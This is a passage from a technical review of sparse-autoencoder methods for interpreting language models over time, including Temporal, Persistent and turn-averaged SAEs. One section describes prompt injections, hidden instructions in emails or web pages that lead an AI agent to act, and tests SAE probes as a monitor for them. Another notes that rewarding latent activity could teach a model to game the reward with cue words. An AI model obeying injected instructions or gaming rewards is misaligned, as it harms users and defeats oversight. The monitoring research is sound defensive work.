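The probes are more informative. Each token in a set of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, was labelled with the question's subject ("semantics"), the question it came from ("context") and its part of speech ("syntax"). Probes limited to a few latents predicted subject and question clearly better with the Temporal SAE than with the other two dictionaries, and part of speech about as well. The same was true on Wikipedia and a collection of web pages. Information about subject and question was concentrated in the high-level latents, while both groups of latents encoded part of speech about equally well.

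The question label is very close to what the contrastive loss trains for, recognising tokens from the same text, so success on it was to be expected. The subject label is a better test, but it isn't independent of the question label, because each question belongs to one subject. Exam subjects also differ in format and vocabulary. Law questions, for example, tend to be long stories about disputes, so a latent could help to identify them without representing anything legal.

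### Changing the match

The most revealing experiment in the paper is an ablation study, which changes one part of the training method and trains again. All the figures below are differences from the standard Temporal SAE on Pythia-160M, using probes with five latents on MMLU.

| Change to the training | Explained variance | Jumps, high-level latents | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
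| Match drawn at random from fewer than 25 tokens back | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Half of the latents high-level | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| A tenth of the latents high-level | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalty on squared change, without non-matches | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

In the first row, the network, text and dictionary size stay the same, but each token is paired with one somewhat earlier in the text instead of the one just before it. The probe for the question gains 11 points and the probe for part of speech loses 10.

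A small calculation suggests why more distant matches move the high-level latents towards longer-lasting variables. Suppose one variable in the activations lasts for about a clause, such as whether the text is inside a quotation, and has a correlation of 0.9 between adjacent tokens, while another lasts for most of a document and has a correlation of 0.99. If each correlation falls geometrically with distance, its average over distances of 1 to 24 tokens is about 0.35 for the clause variable and 0.88 for the document variable. With adjacent matches, the two are almost equally consistent, so a latent for either can lower the loss. With more distant matches, the clause variable is a poor way to recognise a token's partner, and a latent for the document variable works better.

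The two dictionaries look equivalent on explained variance and smoothness alone. The network was identical in both cases, so the choice of pair determined which of its contents five latents could capture. This doesn't make either dictionary wrong, since a network may well represent both clauses and documents. But a count of "semantic" latents in a Temporal SAE depends as much on the pairing as on the network. Bhalla and colleagues advise users to think carefully about the features they hope to find. They don't report variation between random seeds, so the change of −0.02 in semantics could be noise, although the two larger changes probably aren't.

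In the last row of the table, the training penalises change between neighbouring tokens, much as in slow feature analysis, but has no non-matches. The probes for semantics and context got worse by 7 and 10 points, and the latents became less smooth even though the loss penalises change. Some of this could be due to scale, since the same α need not give two different losses the same strength. But it suggests that the high-level latents depend heavily on the comparison between texts. The contrastive loss favours features that distinguish one text from another as well as features that change slowly.

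The same choice arises with video. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the contrastive loss to video patches, which can be matched with patches in the next frame or with neighbouring patches in the same frame. The weight of the loss sets the balance between faithful reconstruction and codes that suit a particular task.

### What else lowers the loss

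The formula shows how wide the range of suitable features is. Suppose that the high-level code consists of one active latent, which marks the token's category out of K equally common ones, and that neighbours always share a category. The similarity is then 1 for matches, while two tokens from different texts have a similarity of 1 with probability 1/K and otherwise 0. In a large batch,

C₁ ≈ log N − 1 + log(1 + (e − 1)/K)

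C₁ is log N for a constant code. A code with two categories lowers it by 0.38, one with eight by 0.81 and one with twenty by 0.92. The reduction approaches 1 as the number of categories K grows.

The formula doesn't depend on what the categories mean, so twenty topics lower the loss as much as twenty websites, authors or languages. Finer categories lower it more, so the code that minimises this loss would identify the individual document. The reconstruction loss and the limited number of latents discourage such a code, because a latent that is useful for only one document doesn't help reconstruct the rest of the training text. Training can still produce many broader *context features*, which are latents that stay active over a stretch of text and mark its topic, style, source or position.

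Position is the least obvious of these. If a window of 1,024 tokens is divided into eight equal stretches, all but seven of the 1,023 pairs of neighbours lie within a single stretch, whereas two tokens from random places in different texts share a stretch only one time in eight. Eight latents that mark the stretches would therefore lower C₁ by about 0.8, twice as much as latents that tell two languages apart. Drawing the match from up to 24 tokens back would change this only a little, since about nine pairs in ten would still lie within one stretch. This is an inference from the loss, not an experimental result, and it requires that the activations encode position strongly enough for the high-level latents to pick it up.

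One way to check that condition is to split the activations by averaging. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) writes the activation of text c at position t as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions, pos(t) is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder is resid. Two neighbouring tokens have the same ctx, and nearly the same pos if pos changes gradually. Tokens from different texts have a different ctx and usually a different pos. Both terms can therefore help to recognise a match.

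Ordinary SAEs do contain latents that track position. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents of Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they measured the rank correlation between the activation's component along each latent's direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They counted a latent as tracking position if the absolute value of the correlation was above 0.4. Latents for the position in a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents for the position in the whole text appeared throughout the network. Ordinary SAEs at layer 12, where Bhalla and colleagues trained their Gemma dictionaries, therefore contain latents that track the distance from the start of the text.

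These latents don't seem to be accidents of SAE training. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of all the frequently active latents from the activations of layer 25 and trained a new SAE on the remainder. The new SAE had almost no such latents, but they came back when the researchers instead removed the same number of less active ones. Sun and colleagues also point out that position is useful to a language model, because predicting a full stop depends on how long the sentence has been going on. A position latent in a Temporal SAE could therefore be a genuine feature of the network, but it would be a mistake to read it as a topic.

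Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a Temporal SAE, although it would be simple to do and Bhalla and colleagues have released their trained dictionaries. If the contrastive loss makes the high-level latents encode position, they should correlate more strongly with a token's distance from the start of the sequence than those of a Matryoshka SAE on the same layer.

Sun and colleagues also describe latents that stay active over long passages but have no constant meaning. Two of them, in layer 12, point in opposite directions. In one text, one was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering towards one of them usually moved the output towards its subject in that text. A judge found only 4% of cases unclear when comparing the output with examples from the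 same text, but 71% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues tentatively suggest that such latents mark which of the current subjects is active. A consistency loss would also favour these latents, since they rarely switch between neighbouring tokens. An annotator who looked at a few similar texts might give them a fixed label that is wrong for other texts.

### Response length in the preference data

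Bhalla and colleagues used their dictionary to study a data set from Anthropic in which people chose the more harmless of two responses. They looked for latents that were more active on average in rejected responses. Many had labels one would expect, such as "crime and malicious activities", but others had unexpected labels, such as "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language".

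The unexpected latents led Bhalla and colleagues to a flaw in the data. Over the first 1,000 examples, rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. The raters had often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a long one that complied with a harmful request. The researchers found that the difference in length correlated more strongly with the activity of the unexpected latents than with the activity of the latents about crime or violence. A public Matryoshka SAE for the same model highlighted features with labels such as "specific bicycle components", which would not have helped. Context features worked well here for finding out what is in a data set.

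It is less clear what the latents represent. The comparison averages over tokens, which removes the most direct effect of length, so the longer responses must differ in some other way. They may contain more formal language and quotations, as Bhalla and colleagues think. Alternatively, a latent that grows stronger with distance from the start of a response would also have a higher average in longer responses, whatever its label. Plotting a latent's value against position, separately for formal and informal responses of equal length, would distinguish the two explanations.

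### Latents that outlast a splice

To test whether the latents follow the content, Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts: a biology question about a herbicide, a letter by Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abelian groups. The eight most active latents mostly switched on and off where the texts met, but some kept firing in later texts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the network retains earlier context and that the dictionary captures this context.

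The idea is plausible, because a language model's attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the start of a new text doesn't erase it. The encoder of a Temporal SAE also can't create an artefact by carrying a latent's value from one token to the next, because it receives only one activation at a time. Whatever keeps a latent active after the splice must be in the activation at that token.

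A latent that stays active across the splice need not reflect a memory of the earlier text. One labelled "Formal language" or "Numbers and years" may be active in both a biology question and an encyclopaedia article because it fits both, and a position latent would be unaffected by the splice. Ordinary dictionaries also have latents that stay active across all four texts, so the observation isn't peculiar to the contrastive loss. The two explanations may also combine, with the network retaining a faint trace of the earlier text and the loss leading the dictionary to devote a latent to it because it helps identify the sequence.

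Researchers could separate these cases with a control that replaces the earlier text but keeps the later text and its position fixed. A latent that responds to memory should change with the earlier text, while one that responds to position or to a broad property of the later text should stay the same. There seems to be no published test of this kind.

### The case for the semantic reading

Bhalla and colleagues defend their latents mainly by arguing that semantic structure appeared without semantic labels in training, and that reconstruction barely got worse. This argument has some force, because if a latent tracks biology questions, the activations must distinguish those questions, and one direction and a threshold must be enough to do so. A probe on the full activation would not show the second point. The results also fit well with their wider claim that ordinary SAEs miss real structure.

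It is less convincing as an argument that the latents are the network's own. The training used no topic labels, but knowing that two tokens come from the same text is a kind of label, and texts differ mostly in topic, source and style. The small loss in reconstruction quality is also weak evidence, since the change of match in the ablation study altered the latents considerably but left the explained variance the same.

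Bhalla and colleagues also tested steering. For about 30 concepts, they found matching latents in their own Temporal and Matryoshka SAEs and in the public Matryoshka SAE, and raised each latent's value by amounts from 10 to 15,000. A language model graded how strongly the output contained the concept and how coherent it was. The Temporal SAE gave the best combinations of the two scores. For example, raising its latent for medical case reports turned the prompt "We find" into a readable case report, even at a high strength. Raising the Matryoshka latent for medical research produced an endless run of digits.

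This shows that the directions can influence the output, but several things complicate the comparison with the public SAE. Steering applies the same push to every token, which, as Bhalla and colleagues note, better suits latents that stay active throughout a text. The public SAE also has narrower labels, which makes success harder. Finally, at least seven of the steered latents, including those for vaccines and for smells, are numbered above 4,000. If the numbering follows the paper's convention, in which the first 20% are high-level, these latents belong to the low-level group, which the contrastive loss doesn't directly affect, so the good results are not due to context features alone.

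*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, gives a mixed picture. It trained a Temporal SAE and several other dictionaries on a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, with 65,536 latents each. One task was to match a passage with another from the same document, among candidates of equal length, when the two had hardly any words in common. The Temporal SAE ranked the right passage in its top five 64.1% of the time, the best result for any dictionary that encodes single tokens. This is strong evidence that its codes capture more than vocabulary, but the task is also the one closest to the contrastive loss, and passages from the same document share a source and a style as well as a subject.

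The Temporal SAE did much worse on the other task. Wang and colleagues searched each dictionary for latents that respond to steps in reasoning, such as backtracking, in which a writer gives up on one approach and tries another. On the original texts, the Temporal SAE detected the most such steps. When they rewrote the passages to keep the backtracking but remove cue words such as "wait", it recognised fewer than 5% of them, while an SAE trained on the average activation of a whole passage, with no contrastive loss, recognised 66%. The latent that looked like backtracking had mostly tracked the cue words. However, the ordinary BatchTopK SAE also scored below 5%, and a loss that favours persistent features gives little help with backtracking, which may last only a sentence or two.

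Wang and colleagues' best dictionary on the retrieval task, which scored 77.0%, learns to predict the average activation of a neighbouring passage. The network processes the two passages separately, and positions restart at zero in each, so context carried over from the first passage and distance from the start of the document can't help predict the second, but source and style still can.

### Latents as topics

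A more radical reading is that topics are what SAE latents represent in the first place. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from *latent Dirichlet allocation*, a classic statistical model of text in which every document is a mixture of topics and every topic is a list of words with probabilities. They replace the words by vectors. A document's embedding D, a single vector for the whole text, is then the sum of many small contributions, each along the direction of one topic. In the limit of very many contributions,

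D = s·Wθ + noise

where the columns of W are the topic directions, θ holds the proportions of the topics, and s is the total strength. Write a = sθ. A document that is 70% sport and 30% finance, with a total strength of 10, has a = (7, 3). If large values of s are exponentially less probable than small ones, all mixtures θ are equally probable and the noise is Gaussian, the most probable a is the one that minimises

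‖D − Wa‖²/(2σ²) + β·Σₖ aₖ

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets how quickly the probability of s falls. This is the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, and the latents' values are the amounts of each topic.

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that treating them as separate, steerable mechanisms may be a mistake. They tested the idea by merging latents into 50 to 500 topics on five collections of text. In one test, a language model had to spot an unrelated word placed among five words from a topic. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time for the SAE and 45% for the best of eight other topic models. The SAE also did better with larger numbers of topics.

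The derivation supports a weaker claim than the one in the title, because the same loss follows from any model in which non-negative amounts of some ingredients add up with noise and large amounts are improbable. Calling the ingredients topics is an interpretation, which is reasonable for the embedding of a whole document but much less so for the activation at a comma. Girrbach and Akata also warn that document embeddings contain information about sentiment, length and style, which their topics may include.

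Still, the result helps explain Temporal SAEs. An SAE learns the components its inputs share, and for vectors of whole documents these are largely themes. The contrastive loss gives the tokens of a document similar high-level codes, so the codes behave more like descriptions of the document. We would therefore expect topic-like latents whether or not the network computes with topics. The steering results don't contradict this, because most of the steered latents were themes and the test was whether the output took up the theme.

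### Use in research on reasoning models

Researchers have begun to rely on these latents to study how training changes a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examines reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a model is rewarded for a correct final answer. The study trains a Temporal SAE on layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at the end of training, freezes it, and applies it to earlier versions of the model and to versions trained only on easy, medium or hard problems. Of the "reasoning" latents, 35 grew stronger only with training on hard problems, five only with easy problems and four only with medium ones.

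The study chooses its reasoning latents with a score that compares their activity on a fixed list of reasoning words with their activity elsewhere. Given what Wang and colleagues found about cue words, some of these latents probably track the vocabulary of reasoning. The study's own inspection supports this for hard problems, where the strengthened latents included ones for the letters that name points in geometry and for subscripts in formulas. The dictionary also comes from the final model, so a latent that seems to emerge during training may look inactive in an early version only because the same information then lay along a different direction.

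The study then uses the latents in training the model. When all attempts at a problem are right or all are wrong, the ordinary reward cannot rank them, so the method ranks them by the activity of the reasoning latents. It also weights individual tokens by how this activity changes later in the response. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 38.4, compared with 36.7 for ordinary training on all the data (another table in the study gives 37.6). Much of the gain came from two more correct answers on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. If the latents respond to words such as "therefore" more than to the reasoning itself, rewarding their activity could teach the model to write those words more often.

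## Dictionaries that carry information across tokens themselves

Some dictionaries combine information from several tokens to encode each one, whereas a Temporal SAE's encoder reads one activation at a time. Temporal crosscoders, which encode a window of neighbouring tokens together, are one example. Such a dictionary can capture an event or a topic that unfolds over many words. But one of its latents may be active only because the dictionary has kept information from an earlier token that is absent from the network's activations at the current token.

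### Do ordinary SAEs assume that tokens are independent?

The case for these designs starts from an assumption in the ordinary loss. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, translate the loss into probabilities. As in Girrbach and Akata's derivation, a larger penalty makes a code exponentially less probable. An SAE's penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens, and a sum in an exponent becomes a product:

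P(f₁, f₂, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λ Σₜ S(fₜ)) = Πₜ exp(−λ S(fₜ))

A product of identical factors, one per token, means that the codes at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution. If one latent has the value 1 at two neighbouring tokens, the L1 penalty is 2λ. The penalty is also 2λ if one latent has the value 1 at the first token and a different latent has the value 1 at the second, so the loss does not favour keeping the same latent active. It also does not account for texts that need more latents at the end than at the beginning.

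In real activations, however, Lubana and colleagues found that the effective number of directions in use grows with position in the text. It stayed nearly constant when they shuffled each text's tokens. They also approximated each activation with a weighted sum of the activations before it. With 500 tokens of context, these sums accounted for up to 80% of the variance.

The 80% measures how well a weighted sum of the earlier activations can match the current one, not how well they predict it, because the calculation uses the current activation to choose the weights. For example, some weighted sum of (1, 0) and (1, 1) matches any point in the plane, including points those two give no reason to expect, such as (−3, 5). If the variance in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations were spread evenly, 500 random directions would account for about 22% of it. Real activations vary more in some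 directions than in others, so 500 activations from an unrelated text would probably account for more.

The independence assumption is also weaker in practice than the formula suggests. The penalty doesn't favour steady codes, but the reconstruction term will still produce them if the activations are steady. Luo and colleagues checked this on ordinary SAEs by measuring how much of the rise in the activation's component along a latent's direction remains some tokens after the latent becomes active. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, so that each sentence was coherent but the whole text wasn't. The signal faded roughly as the distance to the power −0.32 in ordinary documents and −0.9 in shuffled ones. If those curves held exactly, the signal 100 tokens after the latent became active would be 23% of its value one token after in an ordinary document, and less than 2%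 in a shuffled one.

The network processed each shuffled text in a single pass, so it could have carried information forward from earlier sentences. The faster decay therefore suggests that persistence in ordinary documents comes mostly from the text staying on its subject, and less from the network retaining earlier information.

Luo and colleagues also added each latent's value at an earlier token to a plain SAE's reconstruction, with a learned weight for each latent. Values from the previous token removed 0.4% to 0.9% of the reconstruction error, while values from shuffled documents removed none. So plain SAEs seem to lose little contextual information, at least along their latents' own directions, although they may spread it across many latents.

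### Splitting activations into predictable and novel parts

Lubana and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Feature Analysis, which writes each activation as

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

An attention layer computes the predictable code pₜ as a weighted average of the encoded earlier tokens. An ordinary sparse encoder then computes the novel code nₜ from the remainder, xₜ − Dpₜ. Only the novel code has to be sparse.

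The name "predictable" overstates how predictable pₜ is, because the current activation helps to compute it. That activation determines how much weight each earlier token receives and, in the implementation that Luo and colleagues describe, the overall scale of the code. The reconstruction error discourages pₜ from containing anything missing from xₜ but can't rule it out, since an attention layer that works well on average may still bring in irrelevant information at a particular token.

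In the trained dictionaries, the predictable part's share of the reconstruction depends heavily on the measure. On stories, web text and computer code, it supplied between 74% and 81% of the reconstruction's size. Lubana and colleagues consider this consistent with the 80% from the weighted sums, but that figure was a share of variance. The predictable part accounted for only 11% to 17% of the variance here, and the novel part for about 65%. The two measures differ whenever activations share a large constant component. For example, if a number takes the values 9, 10 and 11, always predicting 10 captures 300 of the 302 units of squared size but none of the variance. Much of the predictable part may therefore be whatever neighbouring activations have in common, including things that hardly vary.

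For their main quantitative result, Lubana and colleagues split the activations of short stories by frequency into a slow half and a fast half with roughly equal energy. The slow half contains changes that take about 20 tokens or more to complete a cycle. They then compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each code with the pattern in each half, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

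| Part of the activations | Ordinary SAEs | Novel code | Predictable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow half | 0.35–0.37 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Fast half | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

A code that averages over earlier tokens is almost guaranteed a high score on the slow half. Suppose an activation is the sum of a slow variable and a fast one, each with variance 1, and the fast one is independent from token to token. Averaging ten tokens leaves the slow variable almost unchanged but cuts the variance of the fast one to 0.1, so the slow share rises from 50% to 91%. Any ten-token average has this effect, even without a dictionary. A moving average of the raw activations would therefore be the natural control, and the 0.75 is interesting only to the extent that it exceeds the control's score.

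The column for ordinary SAEs doesn't have this problem, because nothing in their design favours either half. Their codes match the fast half better even though the two halves are equally strong. This supports the complaint, which Bhalla and colleagues share, that ordinary SAEs give too much weight to short-lived detail.

The other experiments also need careful interpretation. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with sharp breaks between events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more alike within an event than across events, while the codes of ordinary SAEs showed little similarity in either case. Tokens of the same event are also close together in the text, so a code that changes slowly from token to token would show the same pattern even if it carried no information about events. Comparing pairs of tokens at equal distances, within an event and across a break, would help distinguish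 the effect of events from the effect of proximity.

In the garden-path sentence "The old man the boat", "the old man" seems to be the subject until the reader sees that "man" is the verb. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predictable codes for the subject, verb and object were nearly the same in both versions, while those of ordinary SAEs varied a lot. They take this as a sign that the predictable code reflects the correct reading. But a code that blurs neighbouring words would also change little when one word changes. And the network processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat".

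Stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Lubana and colleagues placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a long random walk that moved between neighbouring words. The network learned the grid from the walk, and the predictable code reproduced its layout more clearly than the SAEs did. They then used the predictable code to replace part of the activation with the pattern for a different word. For four of the nine words, the network's predictions moved to that word's neighbours, as expected if the code captures the network's own map of the grid. Two of the four also worked with the novel code, and essentially none worked with ordinary SAEs. The success rate is modest, but smoothness alone doesn't explain the successes.

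Lubana and colleagues' loss treats the novel parts at different tokens as independent, though they acknowledge that "one can reasonably argue the residuals need not be." An opening bracket, for example, is new information, but it makes a closing bracket likely later. They also found that the predictable and novel codes compete during training. With Llama models, the novel code often took over suddenly until they changed its sparsity rule. At a deeper layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable code never came to dominate. They suggest that the network discards context there that it no longer needs, so ordinary SAEs may make the better assumption for deep layers. The split between predictable and novel information therefore depends on the layer and, to some extent, on how training happened to go.

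### A fading memory for each latent

The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues has a much simpler memory. The encoder computes new values aₜ from the current activation, as in a BatchTopK SAE. Each latent j then mixes its new value with its previous state:

hⱼ,ₜ = λⱼhⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ,ₜ

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states h. (Here λⱼ is a memory coefficient, not the sparsity weight.) If a latent with λⱼ = 0.9 receives a single value of 10, its state rises to 1, then falls to 0.9, then 0.81, reaching 0.35 after ten tokens. Training sets a separate coefficient for each latent, so nobody has to decide beforehand which latents should be slow.

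Most coefficients end up small, with a median of 0.125 on Pythia-160M. They seem to reflect something about the network. Latents with larger coefficients also have directions along which the network's own activations keep a signal for longer, as measured without using the state. The median also rises with model size, reaching 0.338 on Pythia-12B, although every dictionary has the same design.

To test what the slow latents contain, Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to name the subject at each token. The table shows the probe's scores on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. The middle rows are controls that average the values of an already trained BatchTopK SAE over time.

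| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probe on 1% of latents | Probe on all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 (random) | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with λ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 (random) | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with learned λⱼ | 0.73 | 0.56 (slowest) | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 (slowest) | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of a Persistent SAE's latents, about 164, identify the subject almost as well as the whole dictionary. This is convenient because the ranking needs no labels, and neither control achieves the same concentration. But the best overall score comes from crude averaging across tokens, which adds no latents and ruins the reconstruction. Averaging helps because the subject stays the same for a whole segment, and ten words of a law question identify it more reliably than one. A program that only counted recent words would gain in the same way, so a high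 score doesn't show that the network represents the subject at each token.

Luo and colleagues measured the difference in one text made by joining passages on four subjects. For the slow latents' states, average similarity was 0.57 higher between tokens of the same subject than between tokens of different subjects. For the new values of the same latents, the gap was 0.03, so the subject signal in this example came almost entirely from accumulation inside the dictionary. The high-level latents of a Temporal SAE, which have no memory, had a gap of 0.14, which is smaller than 0.57 but came entirely from the network's activations.

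The slow states are smooth for the same reason, since the formula multiplies every new value by 1 − λⱼ. Luo and colleagues say so, and on Gemma they measured jumps of 0.03 for the slow states and 0.26 for the new values that feed into them, where lower scores mean smoother latents. They also remeasured the two groups of the Temporal SAE.

| Model | Group | Bhalla and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
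|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | High-level | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | Low-level | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | High-level | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Low-level | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The Gemma figures agree, but the order is reversed for Pythia. Luo and colleagues trained their own version with different weights on the two reconstruction losses, which could have changed the outcome. However, the two pairs of Pythia figures have nearly the same values in opposite order, so the columns may also have been swapped, which would fit better with their remark that the contrastive loss makes the high-level latents smooth. More importantly, they found no clear difference between the two groups of latents in how long the network's activations keep a signal along the latents' directions. The contrastive loss may have produced latents that switch less often without finding directions in which the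 network's activations change slowly.

### Remembering a hidden instruction

Luo and colleagues also tested their dictionary as a monitor for *prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. The agent may act on such an instruction much later. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on transcripts of another model's work, trained probes to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted passage, and then applied the same probes up to 350 tokens further on. Probes on fast latents and ordinary SAEs did best at the start but fell towards chance, while probes on the slow states kept a clearer signal.

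They suggest that this retention could come from the decaying state and from new activity of the same latents at later tokens. The formula determines how long the decaying state can last. The slow Gemma latents they list as examples have coefficients between 0.77 and 0.92. Even at 0.92, only 1.5% of a value is left after 50 tokens, and practically nothing after 350. A coefficient at the permitted maximum of 0.999 would preserve 70% after 350 tokens. So unless the probe depends on a few latents with coefficients close to the maximum, the long-distance signal must come mainly from new activity, and hence from something in the network's later activations.

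That something could be the agent's later wording rather than a memory of the injection. Luo and colleagues kept only transcripts in which the attack had failed, so an obvious act such as transferring money couldn't reveal the injection. But an agent may still write differently after encountering one, for instance by remarking that it will ignore an instruction.

They also asked the monitor whether an injection had occurred, and pushed its activation along a direction built from the probe's most important latents. The direction from the slow latents shifted the answer towards "yes" more strongly and consistently than the others did, which shows that it affects the monitor's answer. The stored states, however, exist only in the dictionary, and the monitor has no access to them. If the goal is only to raise an alarm, a memory in the dictionary is useful wherever it comes from, but it is misleading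 as evidence of what the network remembers.

### Averaging over a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, remove the time dimension by averaging a network's activations over one *turn*, a single message in a conversation, and training an ordinary SAE on the averages. They describe averaging as a low-pass filter, which keeps what is spread over many tokens and suppresses what varies between them. The turns in their training data average about 170 tokens. In a turn of that length, a word detector with a value of 10 at a single token adds about 0.06 to the average, while a style feature with a value of 1 at every token adds 1.

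Averaging also nearly erases brief but important details, such as a decisive "not" or one malicious line in a long message. And it can combine features that never occur together. If the first half of a reply is in French and the second half is computer code, the average contains both, and the dictionary may learn a latent for French programming advice that doesn't match any individual activation.

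The reconstruction errors show how unlike ordinary activations the averages are. The table gives the squared error for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct activations divided by their squared size, so a value above 1 is worse than reconstructing every activation as zero.

| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
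| Nested, equal halves | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The nested version is a single SAE in which half of the latents must reconstruct the average and all of them together must reconstruct each token. It does both jobs almost as well as the specialists. The decoupled version uses two separate SAEs, one for the average x̄ and one for each token's deviation from it, xₜ − x̄. This looks like the cleanest split, but it prevents researchers from tracing how one latent affects another. Suppose that someone ablates a turn-level latent by subtracting a vector v from every token. The average also falls by v, and

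(xₜ − v) − (x̄ − v) = xₜ − x̄

The second SAE's input hasn't changed, so its latents can't respond to the ablation at that layer, even if the network would respond strongly. The two sets of latents therefore look causally unrelated because of how the dictionary divides the signal.

Der and colleagues find that turn-averaged latents describe a message more fully than per-token latents. A language model judge compared lists of latent descriptions with a structured summary of the message and chose the turn-averaged list in 88% of comparisons. This result depends on the judge's set-up, and the advantage disappeared when the same judge had to continue a partly written answer. Per-token latents were better for picking out the right message from ten candidates (95%, against 74% for turn-averaged latents), perhaps because they keep the distinctive details.

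One of their examples shows how a description can go beyond the evidence. A model asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 answered 95, when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged dictionary had an active latent labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while no label in the per-token list mentioned an error. The network might be detecting its mistake. But if chatbots nearly always get such puzzles wrong in the training data, a latent for the type of puzzle would get the same label. Checking whether the latent is also active on correct answers to the same puzzles would settle this.

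Der and colleagues trace influence through a conversation by estimating how strongly each latent in one turn affects latents in later layers and turns. To check the estimates, they added a small vector along a latent's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target latent's input. They did this 36,000 times across 300 conversations and three kinds of dictionary. The estimates had the correct sign in almost every case. They also correlated with the size of the measured effect, though less strongly for turn-averaged latents than for latents from the other two dictionaries.

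This confirms that the estimates describe how the network transmits a small push, at least to first order. It is weaker evidence for the latents, because a small enough push along any direction, even a meaningless one, has roughly the effect that the gradient predicts. The tracing also assigns a turn-level latent the same value at every token of its turn, so the value at the first token includes information from the last token, which a network that reads from left to right can't have yet.

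### Links between latents

Temporal-instantaneous models, which researchers applied to language models in 2025, add relations between latents. In a simple linear version, the code at each token satisfies

zₜ = Bzₜ₋₁ + Mzₜ + noise

where B holds links from the previous token's latents and M holds links between latents at the same token. Such a model may learn a link from "Japanese" to "brands". The models come with identifiability proofs but, like the proofs for auxiliary variables, these are about whatever generated the data.

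The text alone could produce such a link. Suppose that a word about brands follows 1% of all words but 8% of occurrences of "Japanese". Any code that recognises the two kinds of word will then show the link, even if it comes from a network that passes no information between tokens. A link in B therefore doesn't show that the network connects the two ideas. A language model may well connect them, though, because it learns to predict text in which they are linked.

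Two checks could distinguish these. Fitting the same model to the network's input vectors, before any layer has combined tokens, would show how much of the link comes from word order alone. Ablating the "Japanese" direction at the first token, while keeping the words the same, would show whether the "brands" latent at the next token depends on it.

### Joining activations from separate runs

A similar experiment can distinguish the dictionary's memory from the network's. The experimenter runs the network separately on two unrelated texts, such as a biology question (A) and a letter (B), then joins the two sets of activations end to end and gives the joined sequence to the dictionary. The network processed B without A in its context, so if a biology latent is more active during B than it would be on B alone, the dictionary must have carried information over from A.

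The full design has four conditions:

| | Dictionary starts fresh at B | Dictionary has read A |
|---|---|---|
| Network has not read A | Baseline | Joined activations |
| Network has read A | Network's memory only | Both memories |

The tokens of B come earlier in the sequence when the network processes B alone. To keep their positions the same, the network in the first row should process a third text of the same length as A before B, and the dictionary should receive only the activations for B.

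For an ordinary or Temporal SAE, the two columns must be identical, because the encoder has no memory.

For a Persistent SAE, the formula determines the effect of joining the texts. After n tokens of B, each latent keeps λⱼⁿ times its last value from A, on top of the baseline. With a coefficient of 0.9, that is 35% after ten tokens and 0.5% after fifty. The lower-left condition is more informative. There, the network has processed both texts, but the researcher resets the dictionary's states at the start of B. If slow latents for biology become active again, the network has kept some information about the question.

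Temporal Feature Analysis has no such formula, because its attention weights depend on both texts. The carry-over should be greatest at the first token of B, because every earlier token belongs to A and the predictable code can only consist of material from A, scaled up or down. The experiment would show how quickly the code recovers as tokens from B accumulate.

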